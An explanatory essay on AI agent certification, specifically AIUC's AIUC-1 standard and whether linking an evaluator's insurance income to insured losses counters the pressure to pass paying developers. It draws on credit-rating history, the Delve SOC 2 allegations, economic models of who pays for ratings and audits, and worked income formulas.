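# Does tying AI evaluators' revenue to insured losses keep certification standards honest?

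## AI certification and the claim that insurance keeps it honest

In AI certification, an outside organisation examines an AI system, or the company that built it, and attests that it meets a stated standard. The organisation is called an evaluator, or a certifier if it issues a certificate. The developer usually pays for the examination, which is a worry because an evaluator that fails too many products may run short of customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling bonds likewise paid the credit rating agencies that graded those bonds, and many of the grades were too generous.

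Some certifiers and scholars think insurance can fix this. If the evaluator also helped to insure the systems it passes, and earned less when those systems caused losses, it would have a selfish reason to keep the standard high.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, has built its business on the idea that insurance keeps AI certification honest. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani helped run METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The company's standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents, which are systems that not only produce text but also act on their own, such as by issuing a refund or changing a booking.

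### What an evaluator does, and what a certificate is for

Kvist and Dattani described an AIUC-1 assessment in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, is an investor in AIUC. AIUC first compares the developer's safeguards with the standard, row by row, to estimate the effort and the price. Reviewers then read internal policies and inspect the code, checking for safeguards such as a plan for handling incidents or a filter that tests whether the agent's answers are based on real source documents. In red teaming, the next step, testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or break its rules. Kvist said the first round can find failure rates as high as 25% on some kinds of attack, and that the rates often drop by 90% after repairs. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter. The developer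 pays a five- or six-figure sum.

Developers want the certificate mostly because it helps them sell. Dattani said that a large company shopping for a customer-support chatbot asks the maker for its AIUC-1 report and finds most of its security questions answered in one document. According to the newsletter Why You Should Join, a startup without such a report has to make custom assurances and hire consultants, and its customers still carry some risk.

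A certificate can also help a company get insurance. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain a policy based on AIUC-1. Kvist told Goldman that systems that pass could get better terms, much as cars with airbags do. Some legislative proposals would add legal protection. California's SB 813, for example, would shield developers from some liability if they met the standard of an approved private body. Dattani dislikes that feature, arguing that companies that create a risk should be responsible for it. Each of these benefits makes a certificate more valuable to developers, and so makes them more tempted to look for one that is easy to get.

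How much people can learn from a certificate depends on the certification bar, which is the level of evidence and performance the evaluator actually requires before it passes a system. This bar can differ from the published standard and is much harder to observe.

A certifier has to decide when to stop testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a research paper that Labenz brought up, human attackers got past every defence they faced, so a low failure rate partly reflects how hard the testers tried. When Labenz asked how AIUC knows it has tried hard enough, Kvist called it a judgement call, which the market settles through the level of assurance people will pay for. Cybersecurity testing works in much the same way, but this means that a team that attacks an agent for a month and a team that attacks it for three days could issue identical certificates under the same standard.

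The scope of certification is another weakness. Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the developer decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. The certificate may cover different tools and data from those a buyer is about to install.

Even people who have studied the standard disagree about what it takes to pass. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, says that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety domain. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that paperwork is not enough there and that the developer must face real attacks. If specialists cannot agree on this, a purchasing department has little chance of working out what a certificate required. Experience will not quickly correct a buyer's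 mistake either, because a badly tested agent may run for months without a serious failure and a well-tested one may fail in its first week.

### The parties, and some insurance terms

Suppose a small software company builds a customer-service agent for airlines. The agent looks up bookings, explains the refund policy and pays small refunds. The software company is the developer, and an airline that licenses the agent is the buyer. The passengers who ask it questions are end users, meaning people or organisations that rely on a certified system, so the airline can be one too. A third party can be harmed without ever using the agent, such as a passenger who booked by telephone and whose passport details the agent emails to someone else.

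The evaluator tests the AI agent and issues the certificate, and the developer then buys a liability policy from a carrier, the licensed insurer whose capital pays the claims. The developer may buy the policy through a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that selects customers, sets prices and commits the carrier to policies in return for commission, but does not pay the claims itself. AIUC is both evaluator and MGA. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, Beazley is the carrier for AIUC's policies.

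The premium is the price of the cover, usually for a year. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the carrier pays anything. The limit is the most the carrier will pay. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of harm, or a cause of harm, from the cover.

What remains after deductible, limit and exclusions is the insured loss. For a harm of size H that no exclusion touches, with a deductible D and a limit L that applies on top of it:

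insured loss = the smaller of L and (H − D), or zero if H is below D

Suppose the airline agent's policy has a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $1 million. If the agent invents a refund rule, as Air Canada's chatbot once did, and honouring it costs $30,000, the insured loss is zero. If honouring it costs $400,000, the insured loss is $350,000. A data leak that does $5 million of damage produces an insured loss of $1 million, and the other $4 million falls on the developer, the airline and the passengers. If the policy excludes data leaks, the insured loss is zero, whatever the damage.

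### Cure or conflict of interest

Labenz asked AIUC's founders what would stop developers from switching certifiers when they disliked a result, as bond sellers could switch rating agencies when they disliked a grade. Kvist replied that Moody's, one of the large rating agencies, had no "financial skin in the game outside of trust". AIUC would have a financial stake, because the insurers' payments to it depend on their profit on the policies. If losses are large, Dattani said, "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less". Kvist added that if the systems AIUC certified kept producing claims, insurers would drop AIUC and it would go out of business.

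The founders also address the opposite concern, that an insurer would require too much. Dattani argued that insurers grow by collecting premiums, so they have no reason to impose burdensome requirements that drive customers away or are unrelated to real risks. They also pay for losses, so they have no reason to set lax requirements. On this account, insurance keeps standards from becoming too strict as well as too lax, which is a stronger claim than saying that it prevents them from slipping.

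Zeltser is wary of the same arrangement. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He sees the rating agencies as the closest precedent and cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. According to Mindgard, Korman's objection applies regardless of how AIUC has set up the insurance.

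A firm that sells certification could face a conflict of interest, because it gains from writing a standard that many customers can meet. If it also does the testing, it is judging a paying client that wants to pass. If it sells insurance too, each customer that passes may also buy a policy, so the insurance that is supposed to discipline the evaluator also gives it another reason to pass customers. The standard may also end up too strict, if the firm that decides what a safe agent needs also earns money from checking it. Some of the startup founders Upstarts Media (2025) canvassed were optimistic about AIUC, while others suspected a "new racket" that they would have to pay for.

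AIUC hands part of the work to outside auditors such as Schellman, which describes itself as an independent assessor only, free of conflicts of interest. But by Schellman's own account, the auditor collects evidence and writes reports, while AIUC conducts the technical evaluation and issues the certificate, so the independent auditor does not make the certification decision. The developer also chooses the auditor, as Zeltser notes, in an industry where firms compete for repeat business and some have promised to be "fast and easy".

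Both sides can be right about the facts, because an evaluator can have one good reason to be strict and several to be lenient. Its behavior will depend on which are stronger.

### Four things that have to be true

A rough inequality makes the comparison easier. Let F be what the evaluator earns by passing a doubtful system: the fee, the likely renewals and any commission on insurance. Let H be the harm to be expected if it passes that system. Only a fraction q of the harm turns into insured losses, and only a fraction s of each insured dollar comes out of the evaluator's own income. A loss that arrives years from now also weighs less than a fee today, so multiply by a discount d, somewhere between zero and one. The evaluator is financially better off refusing the system when

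s × q × d × H > F

Here is the sum with invented figures. Passing the system earns the evaluator $100,000, and the expected harm is $2 million. Half of the harm becomes insured loss, the evaluator gives up ten cents for each insured dollar, and delay takes off a fifth. The expected cost of passing the system is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $2 million, or $80,000. The evaluator comes out $20,000 ahead by passing it, even though its income really does fall with losses. At twenty cents on the dollar the cost would be $160,000, and refusing would pay. (The sum leaves out reputation, and also Kvist's point that insurers might walk away. Both would push towards refusing.)

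So the claim that insurance keeps certification honest is really four claims, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

The first is that the evaluator loses money when it passes a bad system. This isn't guaranteed, because the certificate and the policy are separate purchases. Mindgard describes the insurance as something companies may buy once they have the certificate. Dattani himself expects nearly every valuable use of AI to need outside testing, but thinks some lower-risk uses can do without insurance. If a developer buys the certificate without a policy, no insured loss can reduce the evaluator's income. Like the rating agencies, the evaluator is then paid by the company it judges and has a reputation to protect.

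The second claim is that this loss outweighs what the evaluator earns by passing the system. Some exposure to losses is not enough to establish this, as the invented figures show. Mindgard distinguishes a traditional insurer, which bears claims on its own books, from AIUC, which is exposed through its commission on a carrier's business. How much an MGA can lose in a bad year depends on the contract.

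The third claim is that insured losses track harm to end users. How evenly they track different kinds of harm matters, as well as how much of the total they capture. Suppose the airline agent wrongly refuses refunds of $200 to thousands of passengers, most of whom give up. The total harm may be large, but few claims follow. A leak of passport numbers, by contrast, might bring lawsuits within weeks. An evaluator that watches only its insurance results would test thoroughly for leaks and barely test for unfair refusals. Dattani acknowledged that insurers may not see many of today's smaller AI losses, because companies write them off. Harm can also be hard to prove. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an actuary's account of the pricing problem, Li observes that agents leave a thin audit trail and behave inconsistently, which makes it difficult to work out afterwards what one did and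 why. A victim who cannot show what happened will struggle to make a claim.

The fourth claim is that the signal comes soon enough to matter. AIUC's certificates run for a year, but a disputed insurance claim can take far longer to settle. Dattani recalled that when insurers and their customers fought in the 2000s over whether older policies covered computer failures, the cases took years in court. He suggested two ways to speed things up. A policy can promise to pay a fixed sum as soon as the agent fails in a defined way, without waiting for a judgement. Insurers can also use red-teaming results to set prices before any claims exist. The first would help with failures that someone can define in advance. The second relies on test results from the evaluator, whose honesty is in question.

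Neither helps much with disasters that are rare and very large. Kvist said that nobody yet knows how the biggest AI losses will be distributed, and he expects the insurance to have a coverage limit. If a few catastrophes cause most of the damage, a careless evaluator could look as good as a careful one for years and collect its share of the profits each year.

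## What developers, buyers and insurers each want from an evaluator

Whoever pays an evaluator usually chooses it too, and can choose a different one next year. The payer could be the developer, the buyer who will rely on the system, or the insurer that will cover its losses, and each wants something different from a test.

### When the developer pays

A lenient verdict lets the developer of the airline agent sell now and skip expensive repairs, while a strict one delays or ends the sale. A developer with a good product still gets some value from strictness, because a certificate that weaker competitors cannot get helps its product stand out. An accurate verdict also shows the developer what needs fixing, but the developer can learn that from private testing and then get the certificate it shows customers from a more lenient certifier.

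The developer picks the evaluator and usually decides who reads the full report. The risk of losing renewals pushes the certification bar down.

Concern for reputation pushes an evaluator's standards up. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the theory of gatekeepers, outside firms such as auditors that can stop misconduct by refusing to approve it. A gatekeeper that helps one client cheat risks its income from all the others. Suppose an evaluator has 200 clients who each pay $50,000 a year, and a scandal would drive away 5% of them, costing it $500,000 a year. Passing a bad system to keep one client is then profitable only if the chance of a scandal is below 10%.

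That chance could easily be lower. Langenbucher notes that critics of the theory point out that in many markets nobody can reliably observe a gatekeeper's failures, even afterwards. One client's fees may also be worth more to a firm than its wider reputation. A firm or an employee with little future business to protect may even prefer to be known as accommodating.

### Identical reports in software security

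Software companies have used developer-paid certification for years. In the United States, a company that holds its customers' data often hires an accounting firm to test its security measures and give an opinion on them in a SOC 2 report.

Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that help companies prepare for this. Most are not accounting firms, so they cannot give the opinion, but some refer customers to a network of accountants who can. Accountants interviewed for *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) said the vendors' promises of speed pressure accountants to cut corners. One of them, Sean Linton, said that mid-sized firms face "intense fee pressures". These accountants compete with the firms they criticise, but the incentive they describe is real. An accountant who annoys a vendor may lose every client the vendor would have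 sent, which is more than the single fee lost by failing one startup.

Delve, one of these vendors, had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation and told Inc. in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers. In March an anonymous former customer accused it of fraud. According to *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent the reports to firms that signed them without real checks.

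The main evidence is a set of draft reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. deepdelver found the same sentence about device security in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, in the section where each client is supposed to describe its own system. In the 259 reports that covered a period of months, the test results were also identical, including a missing word. All 259 stated that the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its systems.

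Delve denies the accusations, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly fabricated evidence was standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The Tech (2026) reports that the founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" and that the startup investor Y Combinator has removed Delve from its programme.

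Templates could explain why the descriptions match, but they are a weaker explanation for hundreds of identical test results, because an auditor is supposed to choose tests to suit the client and report the results. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, has since told the people who review accounting firms' work that identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across clients do not meet its standards.

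A customer's threat to go elsewhere can push the price down. By one customer's account, Delve first asked for $15,000, came down to $13,000, and said several times that it could go no lower. When the customer seemed ready to choose a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a security test. A lower price pays for fewer hours of work, though it doesn't necessarily mean a worse audit.

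Reputation was unlikely to help, because SOC 2 reports go only to a restricted group of readers. A buyer who sees one report cannot tell that hundreds of other companies have the same one, and the reports could be compared only after a leak. The AICPA now advises reviewers who see warning signs at a firm to select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, and compare them.

### When the buyer pays

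An airline that pays for testing wants to know whether an AI agent will work with its own booking system and data. It has good reason to want an accurate verdict, since a lenient one could leave it with a faulty agent and an overly strict one could lead it to reject a useful one. Because the airline would choose the evaluator and see the full results, the developer could no longer shop around for a lenient evaluator.

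Evaluators have difficulty getting buyers to pay. Suppose a thorough test costs $100,000 and would save each of 20 airlines $10,000. Together the airlines would save $200,000, but no single airline would buy the test, and each would rather wait for another to publish the results. The evaluator could sell the results only to subscribers, but then passengers and other outsiders would not see them, and the results may leak anyway. Investors commonly paid for bond ratings until the mid-1970s, when photocopiers made it hard to keep the ratings from people who had not paid.

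Some buyers also care little about what a report contains. deepdelver says that quite a few large customers never looked at the company's SOC 2 report and just ticked a box. A purchasing manager who has already chosen a product may find a lenient verdict most convenient, because it completes the file. Other customers asked for the evidence behind the report, such as the results of a security test that had never taken place, and the company lost several deals. An evaluator paid by buyers would have both kinds of customer, and those who only need to tick a box would probably choose the cheapest test.

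Even a careful buyer looks after its own losses first. An airline, for example, saves money when its AI agent wrongly refuses small refunds, so an evaluator working for the airline might not look for unfair refusals.

### A model of who should pay

*Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) uses a mathematical model of bond ratings to compare the parties who might pay for them. Its central problem, that the customer cannot see how hard the evaluator worked, applies to any evaluator.

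In the model, a firm needs one dollar for a project that pays a fixed amount if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project is either good, with a high chance of success, or bad, with a low one, and only a good project is worth funding. Nobody knows which kind it is, including the firm. A rating agency can investigate by putting in effort e, which lies between zero and one half:

chance that the rating is right = ½ + e

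With no effort, the rating is a coin toss. Extra effort makes it more accurate but costs the agency more and more.

An agency that receives a flat fee in advance will take the money and do nothing, so its pay has to depend on the rating it gives and on what happens next. If investors fund only highly rated projects, there are three possible results: a high rating followed by success, a high rating followed by failure, and a low rating, after which nobody learns how the project would have done. The best contract pays the agency only for the result that is the strongest sign of hard work. That result is a high rating followed by success if the project looked promising from the start, or a low rating if it looked poor. The agency is never paid for a high rating followed by failure.

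If the agency can lie about what it found, the contract must also pay it for low ratings to keep it honest. An agency that earns money only from successful high ratings would rate everything highly and hope some succeed.

Loss-linked revenue resembles part of this contract, because the evaluator earns less when a system it passed causes insured losses. It is harder to see how the arrangement pays an evaluator for refusing a system. An evaluator that refuses keeps its testing fee but gives up the insurance commission, so passing the system can still earn it more, even if losses later reduce that commission.

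(The authors do not mean that agencies literally collect such fees. They treat them as a simple way to represent reputation, since an agency that turns out to be right can charge more in future.)

The agency's payment cannot be negative, so the contract can motivate the agency to work harder only by offering a larger reward. The reward needed for the ideal amount of effort is so large that the firm would lose money on the project. Even a planner who cared only about the total benefit to everyone would therefore have to accept less effort.

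A firm that orders its own rating settles for even less. In "good times", when the average project is worth funding even without a rating, the firm could raise the money anyway, so it will pay only for what the rating adds to its own profit. Investors are willing to pay more because they do not care about the firm's option to go without a rating. But the amount they can pay is also limited, because if they raise interest rates too far to cover the agency's fees, another investor can skip the rating and offer the firm a cheaper loan.

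The authors illustrate this with a project that pays $1.80 if it succeeds, which happens 90% of the time for a good project and 30% for a bad one. If good and bad projects are equally likely, solving their equations gives these error rates:

| Who orders the rating | Chance that the rating is wrong |
|---|---|
| A planner who can see the agency's effort | 5% |
| A planner who cannot see it | 21% |
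| Investors | 24% |
| The firm, with one agency available | 28% |
| The firm, with several agencies competing on fees | 34% |

Replacing the firm with investors improves accuracy, but in this example it does much less than making the effort visible would. To get the 5% error rate from an agency whose work nobody can see, the firm would have to give it the entire $1.80 from a successful project, leaving nothing to repay the investors. Competition makes things worse because it drives down the fees that pay for effort. (The model does not show this for a planner, who would always order the most accurate rating available.)

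In bad times, when nobody would fund the average project without a rating, the firm, the investors and the planner all get equally accurate ratings. For AI, this suggests that developer-paid testing is weakest when buyers would install the product without it. If buyers refused uncertified agents, developers would have more reason to pay for a thorough test.

Investors get more accurate ratings, but they order them even when a project is so likely to be good that checking it wastes money. The comparison also assumes that investors can keep a rating from people who did not pay for it. If they cannot, each investor waits for someone else to buy the rating, and nobody does.

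Kashyap and Kovrijnykh also use the model to explain why agencies are slow to admit mistakes. Suppose a project needs money twice, and the agency rates it each time. The agency gives it a high rating, and then the project fails. Investors now want the agency to look again carefully, which means paying it for a downgrade. But if the agency knows in advance that it can earn money by correcting a mistake, it has less reason to avoid making one. The best compromise is to pay the agency too little after an error for it to investigate fully, so it often leaves a bad rating in place. An AI evaluator could face the same problem. If a certified agent causes a loss large enough to eliminate the evaluator's commission for the year, the evaluator has no more commission to lose that year and earns nothing extra by finding out what else is wrong.

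In the model, if the agency bought the project and became the investor, it would bear the gains and losses and work as hard as it should. This is close to what AIUC's founders have in mind. The paper rejects such purchases as a practical policy because agencies that rate trillions of dollars of bonds would need an implausible amount of wealth. An MGA has a similar limitation, since the carrier pays the claims.

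The model assumes that the firm cannot collect several ratings and publish the best one, and that it knows no more about its project than anyone else. A real AI developer can choose among ratings this way and usually knows a good deal about its product's faults. Both assumptions probably make developer-paid evaluation look better than it is.

### When the insurer pays

An insurer wants an evaluator to tell it how much a system is likely to cost it in claims. Suppose one AI customer-service agent causes $20,000 of insured losses in an average year and another causes $200,000. If the insurer adds 25% to the expected losses, it charges $25,000 for the first and $250,000 for the second, which leaves it $5,000 and $50,000 before other expenses. As long as it prices the risk correctly, it has no reason to want the riskier agent to fail the test.

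The insurer has a strong reason to avoid lenient mistakes. If the evaluator mistakes the careless agent for the careful one, the insurer charges $25,000 and can expect to lose $175,000. If the evaluator makes the opposite mistake, the careful developer gets a quote for $250,000 and goes elsewhere, and the insurer loses only its $5,000 profit. So an insurer that pays for testing will probably want the evaluator to err on the side of caution.

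Accurate prices can also make systems safer without any pass mark. The careless developer could save $225,000 a year by making its agent as safe as the other one, so it has good reason to make the repairs if they cost less than that. If they cost more, it may just pay the premium, and passengers will keep using the less safe agent.

Passengers may never know which agent they are using. The insurer chooses the evaluator and receives the results, but it might prefer not to publish them, because rival insurers could use them to identify its safest customers. An airline comparing two agents would then see only that both are insured.

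In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) argues that an insurer may not even buy the test. His model is about professional firms, such as radiology groups, that let AI do much of the work. The AI sometimes fails, and a client cannot tell from a polished report whether anyone at the firm would notice. Only competent firms have staff who catch most of the errors. A competent firm can set itself apart by promising to pay damages when an error gets through, because it will have to pay less often. An insurer takes on part of that promise for a premium and can audit the firm to find out how competent it is.

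Without an audit, the insurer charges a rate based on the average firm in the profession, so competent firms pay too much. In Bauer's illustrative scenario, the insurer pays out 26 cents in claims for every dollar of premium from competent firms. If it audited them perfectly and charged them accordingly, it would pay out 80 cents. An insurer acting alone buys no audit, because the audit costs money and reduces its income. It also buys none if its prices already reflect the kind of firms that make these promises, because the audit would then cost money without changing the premium.

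The audit would also benefit competent firms, which would pay lower premiums and could offer guarantees on more jobs, and clients, who would get better work. But the clients have no contract with the insurer, so it cannot charge them for the benefit. When Bauer counts the firm's gains as well as the insurer's, the best amount of auditing is above zero. Including the clients' gains could raise that amount but not lower it.

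The result depends on strong assumptions that all parties are indifferent to risk, the insurer cannot turn firms away, clients do not learn what the audit found, and a firm can offer only one standard guarantee or none. Most importantly, in the outcome Bauer analyses, only competent firms offer the guarantee. The audit therefore never helps the insurer avoid a bad customer, which is one of the main reasons a real insurer would want one. A real insurer might also lose its best customers to a rival that tested them and offered a lower price.

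So AI insurers may do some testing, but any insurer will pay for testing only as far as it improves its own profits. If a more expensive test would mostly prevent harm that never becomes an insured loss, the insurer has no financial reason to buy it, however much passengers would gain.

Bauer's model also suggests that a large insurance policy is poor evidence of quality if the insurer has not examined the firm closely. A firm that insures 90% of its promise with an insurer that does no audit can promise ten times as much. But the firm then pays only a tenth of any damages itself, and the premium is the same for every firm, so being competent saves it only a tenth as much per dollar promised. The two effects cancel out, and the larger promise does no more than the smaller one to distinguish competent firms from the rest.

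His remedy is a disclosure or documentation standard that would let firms pay insurers to audit them more thoroughly. That might produce more testing, but firms would again be paying their own auditors.

AIUC already combines two of these arrangements by charging developers for testing and earning commission on the insurance. It shares the insurer's interest in avoiding bad risks only to the extent that its commission depends on the policies' profit.

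| | Developer-paid | Buyer-paid | Insurer-paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The buyer, or a group of buyers | The insurer |
| Gain from a strict verdict | A more valuable certificate, if its own system passes | Protection from faulty systems, at the risk of losing useful ones | Fewer underpriced policies, but also fewer customers |
| Gain from a lenient verdict | Quick sales and fewer repairs | An easy purchase, if it only needs the document | More policies sold, at prices that may not cover the losses |
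| Gain from an accurate verdict | A list of faults to fix | A better choice of product | Premiums that match the risk |
| Who sees the result | The developer, and the customers it shows the report to | Those who paid, and others if it leaks | The insurer, which may keep it private |
| Main weakness | The developer can move to an easier evaluator | Each buyer waits for another to pay | Harm outside the policy does not affect the insurer's profit |

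## How an evaluator's income is tied to insured losses

AIUC's income comes from certification fees paid by developers and payments from insurers. Only the insurers' payments can fall when an agent does damage, so AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on how large those payments are relative to the fees and on what its contracts with insurers say.

### Where AIUC's money comes from

Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the price of certification rises with the size of the product and with what the certificate is worth to the customer. AIUC was also trying out certificates for one agent in one customer's setting, such as a bank's support line. He said developers are "really willing to pay" for these because they help win a particular contract.

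For this money, AIUC runs tests and also helps the developer close the gaps it finds, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). Dattani said in *The Trust Gap in AI*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, that developers often need six months to get ready. His colleague David Meyer said that the certification itself takes about eight weeks, with technical tests in the first half and the auditor's review in the second. So AIUC may spend months helping a developer prepare and then judge the result, and a failure would reflect badly on its own advice. AIUC has begun to pass the preparation work to outside firms, though Dattani said it would keep doing some.

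Developers now have more auditors to choose from. When Sensiba announced its provisional accreditation, it listed Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other firms in the scheme. The British standards body BSI also offers the audit of policies and controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba says the auditor must also review code, configuration and logs from the live product. The developer picks the auditor, but AIUC trains it and checks its work, so an auditor that is too lax may lose its accreditation.

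AIUC still runs the technical tests itself because, according to Dattani, it is very hard to know whether someone else has run them rigorously. AIUC is looking for a way to let others run them. Firms that may have no stake in the losses would then do the testing, and AIUC would check their results.

Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, has described its insurance income in two ways. In the 2025 interview he said that insurers would pay AIUC according to "the actual underwriting result", which is the profit left from premiums after claims and expenses. In the 2026 episode he said that insurers pay AIUC a fee for using its test data. He argued that this ties AIUC's revenue to "how well we price the policy" and so gives it every incentive to "hold the bar high". But a flat fee would not fall when losses rose, so the argument works only if the fee depends on how the policies perform. Mindgard describes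 a more usual MGA contract, with a commission on every premium and possibly an extra commission when losses are low. None of these accounts gives the most important number, AIUC's share of the profit.

### The policies so far

ElevenLabs announced the first policy in February 2026. Its agents went through 5,835 tests, but the company did not disclose the policy's limit, premium or insurer. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, reports that developers choose the three to five risks that worry them most and buy cover for those. AIUC's stake is therefore limited to the harms each developer chooses to insure.

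In August 2026 the coding platform Lovable obtained a certificate, with cover through Lloyd's of London. Lloyd's is a market where separate groups of investors, called syndicates, take on risks with their own capital. Dattani said that some of the oldest cyber insurers at Lloyd's had worked with AIUC on an errors and omissions policy, which insures certified companies against claims that their product or service was faulty.

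Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, wrote that "the certifying body also underwrites the risk". Here, underwriting means that AIUC selects and prices the risk, while the Lloyd's insurers pay the claims. Stan also wrote that customers of a certified agent are insured, but this is true only if the developer buys the policy.

Nobody can yet check AIUC's standards against insured losses. Neither AIUC nor its insurers appear to have published any insurance claims. AI insurance policies typically run for a year, according to Kvist, and if ElevenLabs' policy does too, even that one had not finished its first term by December 2026.

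### The income from one developer

Suppose an evaluator certifies a developer, which then buys a policy through it. The evaluator's expected income for the year is

income = F + bP + s[P(1 − b − e) − L]

Here F is only the certification fee, whereas in the earlier inequality it stood for everything the evaluator gained by passing a system. P is the premium, and b is the base commission, the share of the premium that an MGA earns on every policy regardless of losses. The carrier's own expenses take a further share e, which leaves P(1 − b − e) to pay claims. Subtracting the expected insured loss L gives the carrier's underwriting profit, and the carrier pays the evaluator a share s of that profit as profit commission.

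This example uses invented figures. The developer pays a $100,000 fee only if its agent passes, and the premium is $200,000. Base commission and the carrier's expenses are each 15% of the premium, and the evaluator gets 20% of the profit.

The base commission is $30,000, and the carrier has $140,000 left for claims. In a year without claims the profit commission is 20% of that, or $28,000, so the evaluator earns $158,000 altogether. Each dollar of insured loss then takes away 20 cents:

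income = $158,000 − 0.2L

The carrier loses money once L exceeds $140,000, but the evaluator still gains from passing the developer until L reaches $790,000. If the expected loss is $500,000, for example, the premium falls $360,000 short. The evaluator bears a fifth of the shortfall and still gains $58,000, while the carrier loses $288,000.

The two thresholds are so far apart because the evaluator collects the whole fee and the whole base commission but bears only a fifth of the losses. Setting the income to zero and solving for L gives

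L = P(1 − b − e) + (F + bP)/s

With s at 20%, every extra dollar the evaluator earns by passing the developer raises the threshold by five dollars. Some developers can bring the evaluator far more revenue than their own fee, because their customers may seek certification too. ElevenLabs, for example, says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and it invites its customers to get certified. If certifying a platform brought the evaluator another $250,000 in fees from the platform's customers, the threshold would rise by $1.25 million, to $2.04 million (leaving aside any insurance those customers bought).

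Insurance is optional, so when the evaluator runs its tests, it may not know whether a developer will buy any. If half of certified developers do, the evaluator can expect $15,000 of base commission per certified developer, and it loses ten cents on average for each dollar of loss that a policy would cover. The threshold then rises to $1.29 million.

The threshold also depends on whether the evaluator loses its fee when it fails an agent. AIUC's customers commit for a year, so a developer may owe the fee even if its agent fails. The evaluator would then gain only the insurance income by passing the agent, and the threshold would fall to $290,000. But a developer whose agent fails is unlikely to come back the next year, so the true threshold is probably between $290,000 and the earlier figure.

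An evaluator's most common decision is how much more to test an agent. It rarely has to decide whether to reject one for good, because AIUC usually finds faults, waits for repairs and tests again. Suppose another month of red teaming would cost the evaluator $50,000. The evaluator and the carrier together come out ahead if that month prevents more than $50,000 of insured losses. But the evaluator saves only 20 cents of each dollar of losses prevented, so the month must prevent at least $250,000 to cover the evaluator's own cost, or $500,000 if there is only an even chance that the developer will buy a policy.

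The quarterly tests raise the problem again mid-year. Mindgard notes that AIUC has published no procedure for handling a certified agent that fails one. Withdrawing the certificate would put the renewal at risk and would not by itself cancel an insurance policy already in force. The evaluator gains financially only if the threat of withdrawal gets the developer to fix the agent.

### A correct price for a risky agent

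An evaluator that shares in the insurer's profit is, like the insurer, willing to accept a risky agent if the premium is high enough. Suppose the tests show that an agent will probably cause $400,000 of insured losses a year, and the evaluator sets the premium at $600,000. After commission and expenses, the insurer has $420,000, enough to pay the claims and make a small profit. With the other figures unchanged, the evaluator earns $194,000. If it certifies a safer agent, with expected losses of $100,000 and a premium of $200,000, it earns $138,000.

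The airline choosing between the two agents may not notice the difference. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC scores each agent and the score feeds into the insurance policy, but the certificate records only a pass. Meyer said a certified developer also gets a report of about a hundred pages, including test results, which it can show to customers, so a careful buyer could find the difference in the report.

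The developer of the riskier agent might also find $600,000 too much, and keep the certificate without buying the policy. The evaluator would then keep its $100,000 fee and have no financial stake in what the agent does. Developers who know of faults that the tests missed have more reason to buy the policy, because its price is too low for the actual risk. So the evaluator may have to pay for losses caused by faults it missed, but not for those caused by faults it found and let through.

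Because passing an agent is partly a judgement call, a high premium can make a doubtful pass acceptable to everyone at the table.

### Carriers and other MGAs

A carrier that tested agents for itself and charged nothing for certificates would have a much stronger incentive to keep its standards honest. With the same premium and costs, it would stop gaining once losses reached $140,000, because it bears every dollar of loss. If it also sold certificates for $100,000 each, that threshold would rise to $240,000, still far below the MGA's $790,000.

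Munich Re, a German insurance group, comes closer to this arrangement because it puts its own capital at risk. According to the website Insure Your Agent, Munich Re's aiSure business has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and its subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026, distributed through partner carriers.

Even a carrier may keep only part of the risk. Dattani pointed out that much of it often ends up with reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers. A carrier that passes on half its premiums and half its losses still starts losing money at the same point, but it gets only half the benefit of any extra testing it pays for.

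Armilla, a Toronto company, has a structure more like AIUC's. It is a Lloyd's coverholder, meaning syndicates have authorised it to issue policies on their behalf. According to Agent Insured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*, the syndicates set the limits and the criteria for accepting customers, and Armilla applies them case by case. The Lloyd's insurer Chaucer underwrites Armilla's AI liability policy, according to Armilla's launch announcement. Armilla raised the limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026 (Armilla, 2026).

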